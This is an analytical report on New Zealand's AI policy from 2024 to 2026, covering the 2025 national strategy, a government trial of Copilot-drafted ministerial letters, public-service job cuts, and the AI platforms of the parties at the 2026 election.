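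Cabinet approved publication on 30 June 2025. The minute (CAB-25-MIN-0216), in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), records Cabinet's agreement to signal "a light touch, principles-based approach to AI". The 2024 minute did not include the words "light touch".

Cabinet also agreed that the strategy would commit New Zealand to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This could have been the most consequential sentence in the minute, but it does not appear in the published strategy. Reti had permission to make only "minor" amendments, and dropping a commitment Cabinet had specified seems more than minor. The commitment's effect would have depended on the comparator countries, which ministers did not name. Rules as strict as the European Union's AI Act would have been allowed if ministers meant small European economies such as Denmark and Ireland, but the limit would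 have been much tighter if they meant Australia.

In the Cabinet paper that MBIE released, Reti explained openly why he wanted a strategy. New Zealand was the only OECD country without one. It ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another, and he noted that many such indices give credit for having a strategy. He expected the forthcoming business guidance to be "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important". The strategy had no new funding of its own, and it had no regulatory impact statement because it proposed no regulatory change.

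MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence*, published on 8 July 2025, is mainly about getting firms to use AI that others have built. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, often cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. MBIE argued that economies of scale favour bigger countries, and that New Zealand firms would do better to adapt existing models to farming, health care and other local needs. This is a sensible use of limited money. Adrian Clark, an associate professor at the University of Canterbury, agreed in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, though he thought New Zealand could still compete in research on other kinds of AI.

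The strategy names four barriers to adoption and sets an action against each.

| Barrier | What MBIE found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | Some firms don't know how existing law applies to AI or what new duties may follow | A commitment to stable, light-touch policy, with changes to existing law when needed |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Firms lack expertise and worry about privacy, security and bias | *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* |
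| Lack of understanding and perceived value | In one survey 97% of workers had heard of AI, but only 34% could clearly explain it | Publishing the strategy |
| Lack of skills | 43% of non-users in a 2024 Datacom survey gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses, tertiary funding, company training and help for business mentors |

The third action is circular, because a firm that sees no use for AI is unlikely to read a national strategy about it. The fourth is largely under way already. The 2025 Budget provided $213 million for tuition and training subsidies and $64 million for science, technology and other priority subjects, but MBIE did not say how much of this would go to teaching AI.

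The business guidance, which fulfils Collins's 2024 promise, is the most useful of the four. It covers governance, purchasing, cyber security, privacy, intellectual property, data quality and human review.

MBIE was right to worry about small firms. It cited a survey in which 68% of New Zealand's small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, 38% were not planning to adopt it. The two surveys asked different questions, so the true gap may be smaller.

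### The $75 billion forecast

In his Cabinet paper, Reti cited a prediction by Accenture and Microsoft that generative AI could add up to $75 billion to the economy by 2038 and raise GDP 15% above baseline forecasts. The strategy gives $76 billion, attributes it to "industry research" and cites only Microsoft. An earlier draft also mentioned work by the Treasury and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, but the published version includes no independent check of the Microsoft figure. Microsoft sells generative AI and Accenture advises companies on adopting it, so both stand to gain if governments and firms believe the number. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, Lensen (2025) questioned whether Reti could justify his claims about productivity and growth.

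Microsoft also supplied Copilot, a tool used in writing the strategy. In response to an official information request from Lensen, MBIE (2025) said its staff received Copilot licences around May 2025 and used the tool to compare documents, generate ideas, rewrite passages and clarify citations. Rae (2025), an MBIE manager, later confirmed that staff had also used Copilot to help summarise the consultation feedback, and said they had checked the results against the raw data. There is no evidence that this affected the forecast, which Microsoft had published the year before.

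### What the April draft contained

MBIE's April 2025 draft, *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, was a more conventional policy document. It followed the OECD's five recommendations to governments and included a table of actions running to 2027 and beyond. It had sections on national security, health care, the public service, computing power and data centres. The published strategy replaced this structure with the four barriers and dropped the timetable.

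Some of the cuts make sense, because MBIE aimed the final version at private firms and Collins was handling the public service separately. Many entries in the timetable, such as changes to investor visas, were also already government policy. But two of the items cut concerned regulation that mattered to the private sector. One was a "potential review of copyright policy for AI" from 2027. The published text instead says that New Zealand will monitor international developments.

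The other was medical technology. According to the draft, AI firms and their prospective buyers in the health system saw the lack of "enabling regulation" as a problem, because they needed certainty that products were clinically validated and safe. The government was exploring "risk-based, proportionate regulation" in response. That work may have continued elsewhere, but with its removal the strategy lost its best example of rules encouraging adoption. The draft also described the government's general approach as "proportionate and risk-based", the wording of the 2024 minute, but the final version changed this to "light-touch and principles-based".

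### How people received it

Business groups welcomed the strategy. Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business Chamber, told RNZ that it would give "clarity and confidence" to smaller firms that did not know where to start. Mace (2025), in *Govt’s AI ‘strategy’ is nothing of the sort, says tech sector*, reported complaints from technology companies that it lacked specific commitments and measurable goals. The April timetable would have answered some of that criticism. Reti had already argued in his Cabinet paper that the government should set policy, explain its plans and lead by example, and that much of the rest was up to business and academia.

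In RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), Lensen called the strategy "worryingly light" on ethical and social issues and said principles could not reduce harm without clear legislation and well-funded enforcement. MBIE says in the strategy that the OECD Principles require no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law", and that the government can update the law when new risks emerge.

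Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, had already raised the problem with that reply in a comment that Reti included in the Cabinet paper. Webster still saw no need for an AI-specific law, but a year after asking for an analysis of where existing regulations worked well and where gaps were driving public concern, he had "yet to see" one. He cited a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which four out of five New Zealanders did not think current AI regulation was adequate. He suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step. In the paper, Reti promised to update existing frameworks "based on evidence", but neither the paper nor the minute assigned anyone to collect the evidence. When MBIE wrote to Lensen in September, its example of adapting existing law was the biometrics code, which Webster's office had made.

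Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, warned that clerical and administrative workers risked losing their jobs, and that the strategy dealt only superficially with AI surveillance and automated management. Reti's paper says that MBIE had agreed with BusinessNZ and the council to establish measures and monitor workforce trends. This could help the government anticipate job losses, but it would do less for workers whose employers already use software to monitor them.

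### Māori data and the Treaty

Lensen also pointed out that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi. The April draft didn't either. He worried about systems designed overseas, such as an American health-care tool that nobody had validated for New Zealand's population. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI and data governance, noted in a July presentation (Taiuru, 2025, *AI and data governance*) that the strategy also left out the principles of Māori data sovereignty.

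Data sovereignty concerns authority over data as well as privacy. The Privacy Act protects identifiable individuals, but a recording of a tribal story or a collection of Māori-language speech can matter to a whole community even when it reveals nothing private about anyone. On this view, Māori should decide whether a company may train a model on such material, on what terms, and who benefits.

The strategy accepts part of this. One case study describes Māori knowledge and data as taonga (treasures) and acknowledges the risk that companies will use cultural knowledge to train models without consent. MBIE responded that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, was "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misappropriation, and that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published guidance on using Māori data. Neither step gives Māori a right to refuse the use of their knowledge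 or data. The strategy also praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori charity whose speech-recognition model transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy.

Not all Māori experts objected. Taiuru told the Science Media Centre that the strategy documents' many references to Māori amounted to "a fair and representative consideration", and that other laws protect Māori rights whether or not a strategy repeats them. He mentioned the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which has a Treaty clause. Taiuru chairs the Māori advisory panel of the AI Forum, an industry body, and the panel had given MBIE feedback on the draft. His point is sound for official statistics, but the Act's Treaty clause gives little help against a private company that copies Māori material from the internet.

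Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at Victoria University with Ngāpuhi, Ngāti Porou and Whakatōhea ancestry, wanted Māori to share in governing AI as a Treaty partner. He feared deepfakes of Māori leaders and biased decisions by public agencies. The GCDO lists the Treaty among the obligations agencies must respect when they use AI, but the Ministry for Regulation (2026) acknowledged, in reply to an information request, that no specific Māori expertise had gone into its AI guidance for regulators. It said the guidance was high-level and directed readers to more detailed sources on data sovereignty and the Treaty.

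### The 2025 open letter

On 1 September 2025, more than 20 experts published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins. IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation* reported that the experts considered current law inadequate against harms such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias. Lensen wrote the letter with Chris McGavin, his partner in an AI consultancy, and law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway. The experts asked for a bipartisan effort to regulate AI based on managing risk, and for a national AI oversight body.

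More than 500 people had signed the letter by November, including the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* later put the number above 800. Members of the public could sign, so the total measures support for it more than expert opinion.

The signatories wanted different things from regulation. Lensen thought the European Union's AI Act was a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needed. McGavin would accept either a standalone Act or changes to existing law. Knott saw no need for a New Zealand Act governing how multinational companies develop AI, and wanted the oversight body to coordinate legislation on how people use AI. He cited a bill to make search engines bargain with news publishers, which MPs were considering without properly recognising that Google's AI summaries had changed the problem.

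McGavin and Reti agreed that uncertainty was holding firms back. Reti expected a promise of light and stable rules to reassure them, but McGavin thought the absence of clear rules caused both the uncertainty and public distrust. The medical firms in MBIE's April draft are evidence for McGavin's view, at least for products that can injure people. Reti is more likely to be right about a shop that uses AI to write advertisements.

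Luxon and his ministers do not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a letter MBIE sent Lensen four days later about his information request. It restated the preference for adapting existing law over a standalone AI Act. That does not answer the open letter, which called for binding rules and an oversight body but did not insist on a single Act.

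## The dispute over an AI office and new rules in 2026

MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* describes the light-touch approach as a way to give businesses clarity while leaving the government free to respond to new technology. Ministers also wanted firms and public agencies to use AI more without losing public acceptance. By 2026 the political argument was about whether existing departments could manage all of this or New Zealand needed a central AI office and new rules.

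### Business use and public trust

The figures on business use are too inconsistent to show whether the policy worked. In a one-page summary of the 2025 strategy, MBIE put AI use among large firms at 67%, almost the same as the 66% Datacom found in July 2024. Those two figures show no sign of growth under the policy.

MBIE's numbers for small and medium-sized firms seem to contradict each other. The summary repeats the strategy's figure of 68% with no plans for AI, but MBIE's *Use of artificial intelligence relating to the South Island portfolio* cites data showing that 82% were adopting or actively using it. The surveys probably covered different kinds of firm or defined use differently. Neither survey's question matches those in the surveys Collins cited in 2024. Officials compared the 82% with a global average of 75%. If firms in other countries took up AI nearly as fast, better and cheaper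 tools probably explain more of the growth than New Zealand ministers' decisions do.

Public trust is also hard to track. The surveys that Collins and Webster cited both found considerable unease, but their questions differed, so they can't show whether that unease has grown.

TUANZ, an association of technology users, still thought in July 2026 that trust would shape how widely New Zealanders adopted AI. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Tuanz urges trust rules for New Zealand generative AI* that the association wanted explainability rules for high-stakes decisions, a national standard for human oversight, investment in domestic AI work and practical help for smaller firms. TUANZ wanted some additional rules to encourage uptake, which Reti had expected light rules to do.

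### MBIE drops its own AI policy

MBIE, which wrote the national strategy, abandoned an AI policy for its own staff. Around May 2025, an internal AI Council told the ministry to prepare a policy on responsible use. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, worked on it. MBIE consulted staff from December to late January and received almost 90 submissions. Staff and their union, the Public Service Association (PSA), raised concerns about risk assessment, approvals, training and the lack of attention to Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty.

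MBIE abandoned the work in March 2026 without telling its staff. RNZ's Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, based this account on documents that the ministry took more than 100 working days to release. MBIE explained that it wanted to "normalise" the use of AI and manage it through existing oversight of technology. The PSA said it had "heard nothing since" it commented on the draft in January.

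This was Collins's argument against an AI Act, applied inside one ministry. It has some merit, because ordinary rules on security, privacy and software already cover much of what can go wrong when an official uses a chatbot, and MBIE had drafted its 2025 guidance on Copilot in line with its existing IT policy. But general IT rules are unlikely to settle whether someone who writes to a minister should be told that software drafted the reply. Having an AI policy also doesn't prevent an agency from using AI. The Ministry for Regulation's *Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025), released in response to an information request, included a written AI policy and a list of five approved suppliers or tools, among them Copilot and ChatGPT.

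### The trial of AI-drafted letters

Also in March, MBIE tried using Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. It worked with researchers from Victoria University of Wellington. Templer and Jackson, in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, explain that the team tested three ways of writing prompts on 30 cases and picked the best. Seven people with varying experience of AI and ministerial letters then used it to draft replies. Four of them had supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents, and three did not. Experts and managers marked each draft out of 30 for qualities such as accuracy, tone and agreement with policy. The average scores were:

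| Difficulty of letter | With supporting material | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Difficult | 24.3 | 23.3 |

The supporting material made a large difference to simple letters, where someone has usually answered the question before, and very little difference to difficult ones. With so few people, though, one poor drafter could move an average by several points. The group without material did worse on simple letters than on difficult ones, which suggests chance played some part. The assessors judged every simple and moderate draft from the first group ready to sign off. The team also estimated that drafting was four to ten times faster, but called this anecdotal.

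According to the assessment report that Pennington obtained, when Copilot wrote on behalf of ministers it went outside the minister's portfolio, made things up by generalising, used the wrong tone and left placeholders unfilled. Officials whom the team interviewed had also found it "less good at saying 'no'".

The human checks were a bigger concern. Most participants accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, which the assessors said increased the risk that invented material would get through. The assessors relied on MBIE's existing review process to catch such material. That may work while experienced officials review a modest number of letters, but it will be harder if AI produces many more drafts and fewer officials remain to read them.

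The researchers recommended that the ministry require a person to check every AI-drafted letter before it is sent, adopt a governance and transparency framework, and be open with the public about how officials use Copilot. They also proposed that new staff avoid AI for six months so they could learn the work first. But they wanted MBIE to expand its use of AI "across all common processes" within one to two years, and to consider using it for briefings and draft Cabinet papers.

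MBIE told RNZ that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. It had clearly accepted some of the expansion. Templer and Jackson list a rollout of Copilot-assisted drafting to other portfolios, along with training and approved reference material. They also describe plans to start testing AI agents in November 2026. Agents can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one, so an agent could sort a letter by difficulty, find the relevant policy and write a first draft. MBIE was planning to use the software for more tasks after dropping the policy that could have provided the governance its researchers wanted.

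Fleur Fitzsimons, the PSA's national secretary, said the ministry had not told the union about the trial or involved it in plans to expand. She argued that the results showed AI works only when trained staff check every word, and that a chatbot could not "pick up the slack" for thousands of experienced public servants. The scores for simple letters were better than she suggested, but the recommendation for mandatory review supports her main point.

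### The plan to cut 8,700 jobs

Fitzsimons was referring to the plan Finance Minister Nicola Willis announced in May 2026 to cut 8,700 core public service jobs by 2029. *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), an RNZ article republished by IT Brief, examines 16 government documents on how ministers reached that decision. Officials had been working towards a workforce of 60,000 when Paul Goldsmith, the minister for the public service and digitising government, told them in April to start from 55,000. They warned that the lower number could increase the risks to performance and suggested allowing until 2031 to reach it.

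Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, supported the 2029 deadline and was open to an even lower number. He told Goldsmith that it would take a "much [more] aggressive/targeted approach to AI" and a higher tolerance for risk. He thought this would produce a less fragmented public service that cost less and delivered better services. Willis had criticised the sector's "dangerously slow take-up" of digital technology and AI.

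RNZ found little detailed modelling in the documents of what the extra AI would cost or save, a serious omission when the timetable depends on that AI. Faster drafting of letters is useful, but it is little evidence that AI can take over the work of a lawyer or a policy analyst. The government had said that cuts would fall on back-office roles, including IT staff. The Public Service Commission itself warned that losing these staff could harm services and slow the uptake of new technology if ministers did not manage the cuts carefully.

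In a May 2026 memo, the Prime Minister's department, DPMC, told Luxon that its chief executive, Ben King, had directed managers to pursue the "muscular adoption" of AI on an "aggressive timeline". The department had put a basic version of Copilot on every desktop.

### Whether New Zealand needs an AI office

Academics asked for a national oversight body in the 2025 open letter. In September 2026 academics again called for a national AI office or institute, and preferred domestic oversight to relying on a global pact. That preference makes practical sense. An international agreement might restrain the companies that build the most capable models, which New Zealand can hardly do alone, but it could take years to negotiate and would probably not settle how a New Zealand agency should use software to decide who gets a benefit. A domestic office could start on that question immediately, and it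 would give the country specialists to send to international talks.

National did not want a separate AI office or safety agency, and preferred to spread responsibility across departments. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, told RNZ in October that the 2025 strategy was "proportionate to the risks that are there", as quoted in News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). She warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and wanted New Zealand to be among the "fast followers of good practice".

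A small country can reasonably follow others, since it can avoid their mistakes, but somebody has to watch what they do and decide when to copy it. David Seymour, ACT's leader and the Minister for Regulation, said there should be "somebody in government" monitoring developments overseas to ensure that New Zealand really was a fast follower. He was much less keen on Labour's proposed online safety regulator, because he thought the Department of Internal Affairs (DIA) already had one.

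The New Zealand Labour Party launched its *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* on 9 September 2026. The party argued that National relies too much on existing law and on decisions by overseas technology companies. It promised an Office of AI within DPMC, a senior minister responsible for AI and a published programme of work for the whole of government. The office would coordinate policy, develop standards for responsible use, set expectations for government purchasing and prepare a long-term workforce plan. Labour said it would use existing resources, but its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what the whole plan would cost.

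Seymour's objection to the regulator is only partly right. The government was already planning a regulator for its ban on social media for under-16s, and Labour proposed to widen that regulator's mandate and possibly make it independent of DIA. Someone who thinks the planned mandate is enough can fairly oppose the wider mandate, but Labour's proposal would not duplicate the work of an existing body.

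### How far Labour and the Greens would go

Labour promised "a proportionate approach to regulation", wording similar to Collins's, and did not propose a standalone AI Act. It also promised to review how privacy, consumer and employment law apply to AI, which is close to the review the Privacy Commissioner had wanted since 2024. The strategy promised only to monitor copyright developments overseas, but Labour would create a framework for creators to control how AI companies use their work and be paid for it. Labour would also ban non-consensual deepfake pornography, set standards for using private information such as health data, and work with iwi and hapū (sub-tribes) on the ownership and governance of Māori data.

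Labour wanted to align standards with Australia where New Zealand would benefit. Australia has dropped its planned guardrails and, like New Zealand, relies mainly on existing law, so alignment would add less regulation than it might seem to. The two countries differ more in their institutions. In November 2025 Australia announced an AI Safety Institute to study advanced systems and advise government, while National has rejected a separate agency of that kind. Shared standards could still spare firms that trade in both countries from meeting two sets of requirements.

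The sharpest disagreement about the use of AI in government concerns automated decisions. Labour objected that National had changed the law to allow them at the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which pays benefits. Labour's plan would require a person to remain accountable for any government decision that affected someone's access to a service. That promise needs more detail because, as MBIE's trial shows, an official can be formally accountable for a decision while approving almost everything the software produces.

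The Greens offered a stronger protection in the plan they launched on 12 October. According to News Wire, they would ban fully automated decisions in public services that could make a substantive difference to someone's life. People could challenge decisions made with the help of AI or opt out of them. Agencies would list their AI systems in public registers, and high-risk algorithms would face audits. A register would help benefit applicants find out that an agency had used AI, which they need to know before they can challenge its use. The right to opt out could be expensive, because agencies would have to keep enough trained staff to decide those cases without software.

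Co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick and her party also wanted labels on AI-generated content and a refusal to buy or deploy autonomous weapons. Like Labour, they would start with an AI office in DPMC, but they would then turn it into an independent AI Commission. Independence matters because DPMC is itself trying to adopt AI as fast as it can. An office inside the department would be well placed to coordinate other agencies, but its staff might find it awkward to criticise their own chief executive's programme.

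The parties were closer on data centres. National would require those built for AI to bring new "firmed" power, which stays available when wind and solar generation fall. Labour would make them secure their own renewable supply, pay their connection costs and use less power at times of peak stress. The Greens wanted new AI facilities to be powered entirely by new renewable generation, and the largest data centres to undergo environmental impact assessments. In July, after the Datagrid project in Southland was approved, they had called for a one-year pause on new consents. Swarbrick described the pause in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* as "breathing room" to write new rules.

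National's position on electricity is hard to reconcile with its warnings about regulating before problems occur. National would impose a duty on AI data centres before they connect, to prevent price rises that many of them have not yet caused. A possible defence is that a data centre's demand for electricity is much easier to predict than a chatbot's effects. But the proposal still means that National accepts rules aimed specifically at the AI industry when it thinks the risk is clear enough.

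### The November election and the coalition talks

New Zealanders voted on 7 November 2026. The final count, released on 27 November, gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, as News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026) reported. National had lost two seats since the preliminary count. The three parties needed the centrist Opportunity Party, which Luxon had repeatedly refused to work with during the campaign. He promised to take "as long as it takes" to reach an agreement that could last a full term, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

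Luxon met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November. There was still no agreement on 1 December, when Chapman (2026) set out the obstacles in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*. Wong wanted to protect the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, while ACT had campaigned on winding it up. She also opposed Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, becoming foreign minister. Seymour hoped for a government by Christmas, but Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought one unlikely before the new year. Wong had not ruled out another election.

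Luxon remains caretaker prime minister in the meantime, and by convention a caretaker government avoids major new policy, so the 2024 and 2025 Cabinet decisions on AI stand for now. Collins no longer holds either portfolio under which she wrote the 2024 paper. Reti succeeded her in science, innovation and technology, and Goldsmith later took over digitising government, though the coalition talks could change both appointments.

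Opportunity's votes could matter to AI policy, but it is less clear where its plans fit in the dispute over an AI office. *Opportunity Party names election candidates* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March the party promised policies on "harnessing AI", along with a land value tax, a flat income tax and a citizen's income. Wong had discussed a universal basic income in February, amid concern that AI would displace workers (RNZ, *The Opportunity Party calls for rethink on retirement policy*, 2026). A guaranteed income would help people who lost their jobs to AI, including public servants, but it would not help anyone whom an automated system had wrongly refused a service. National and ACT resisted new AI institutions during the campaign, so a deal with them would probably leave the light-touch approach in place unless Wong made changing it a condition.
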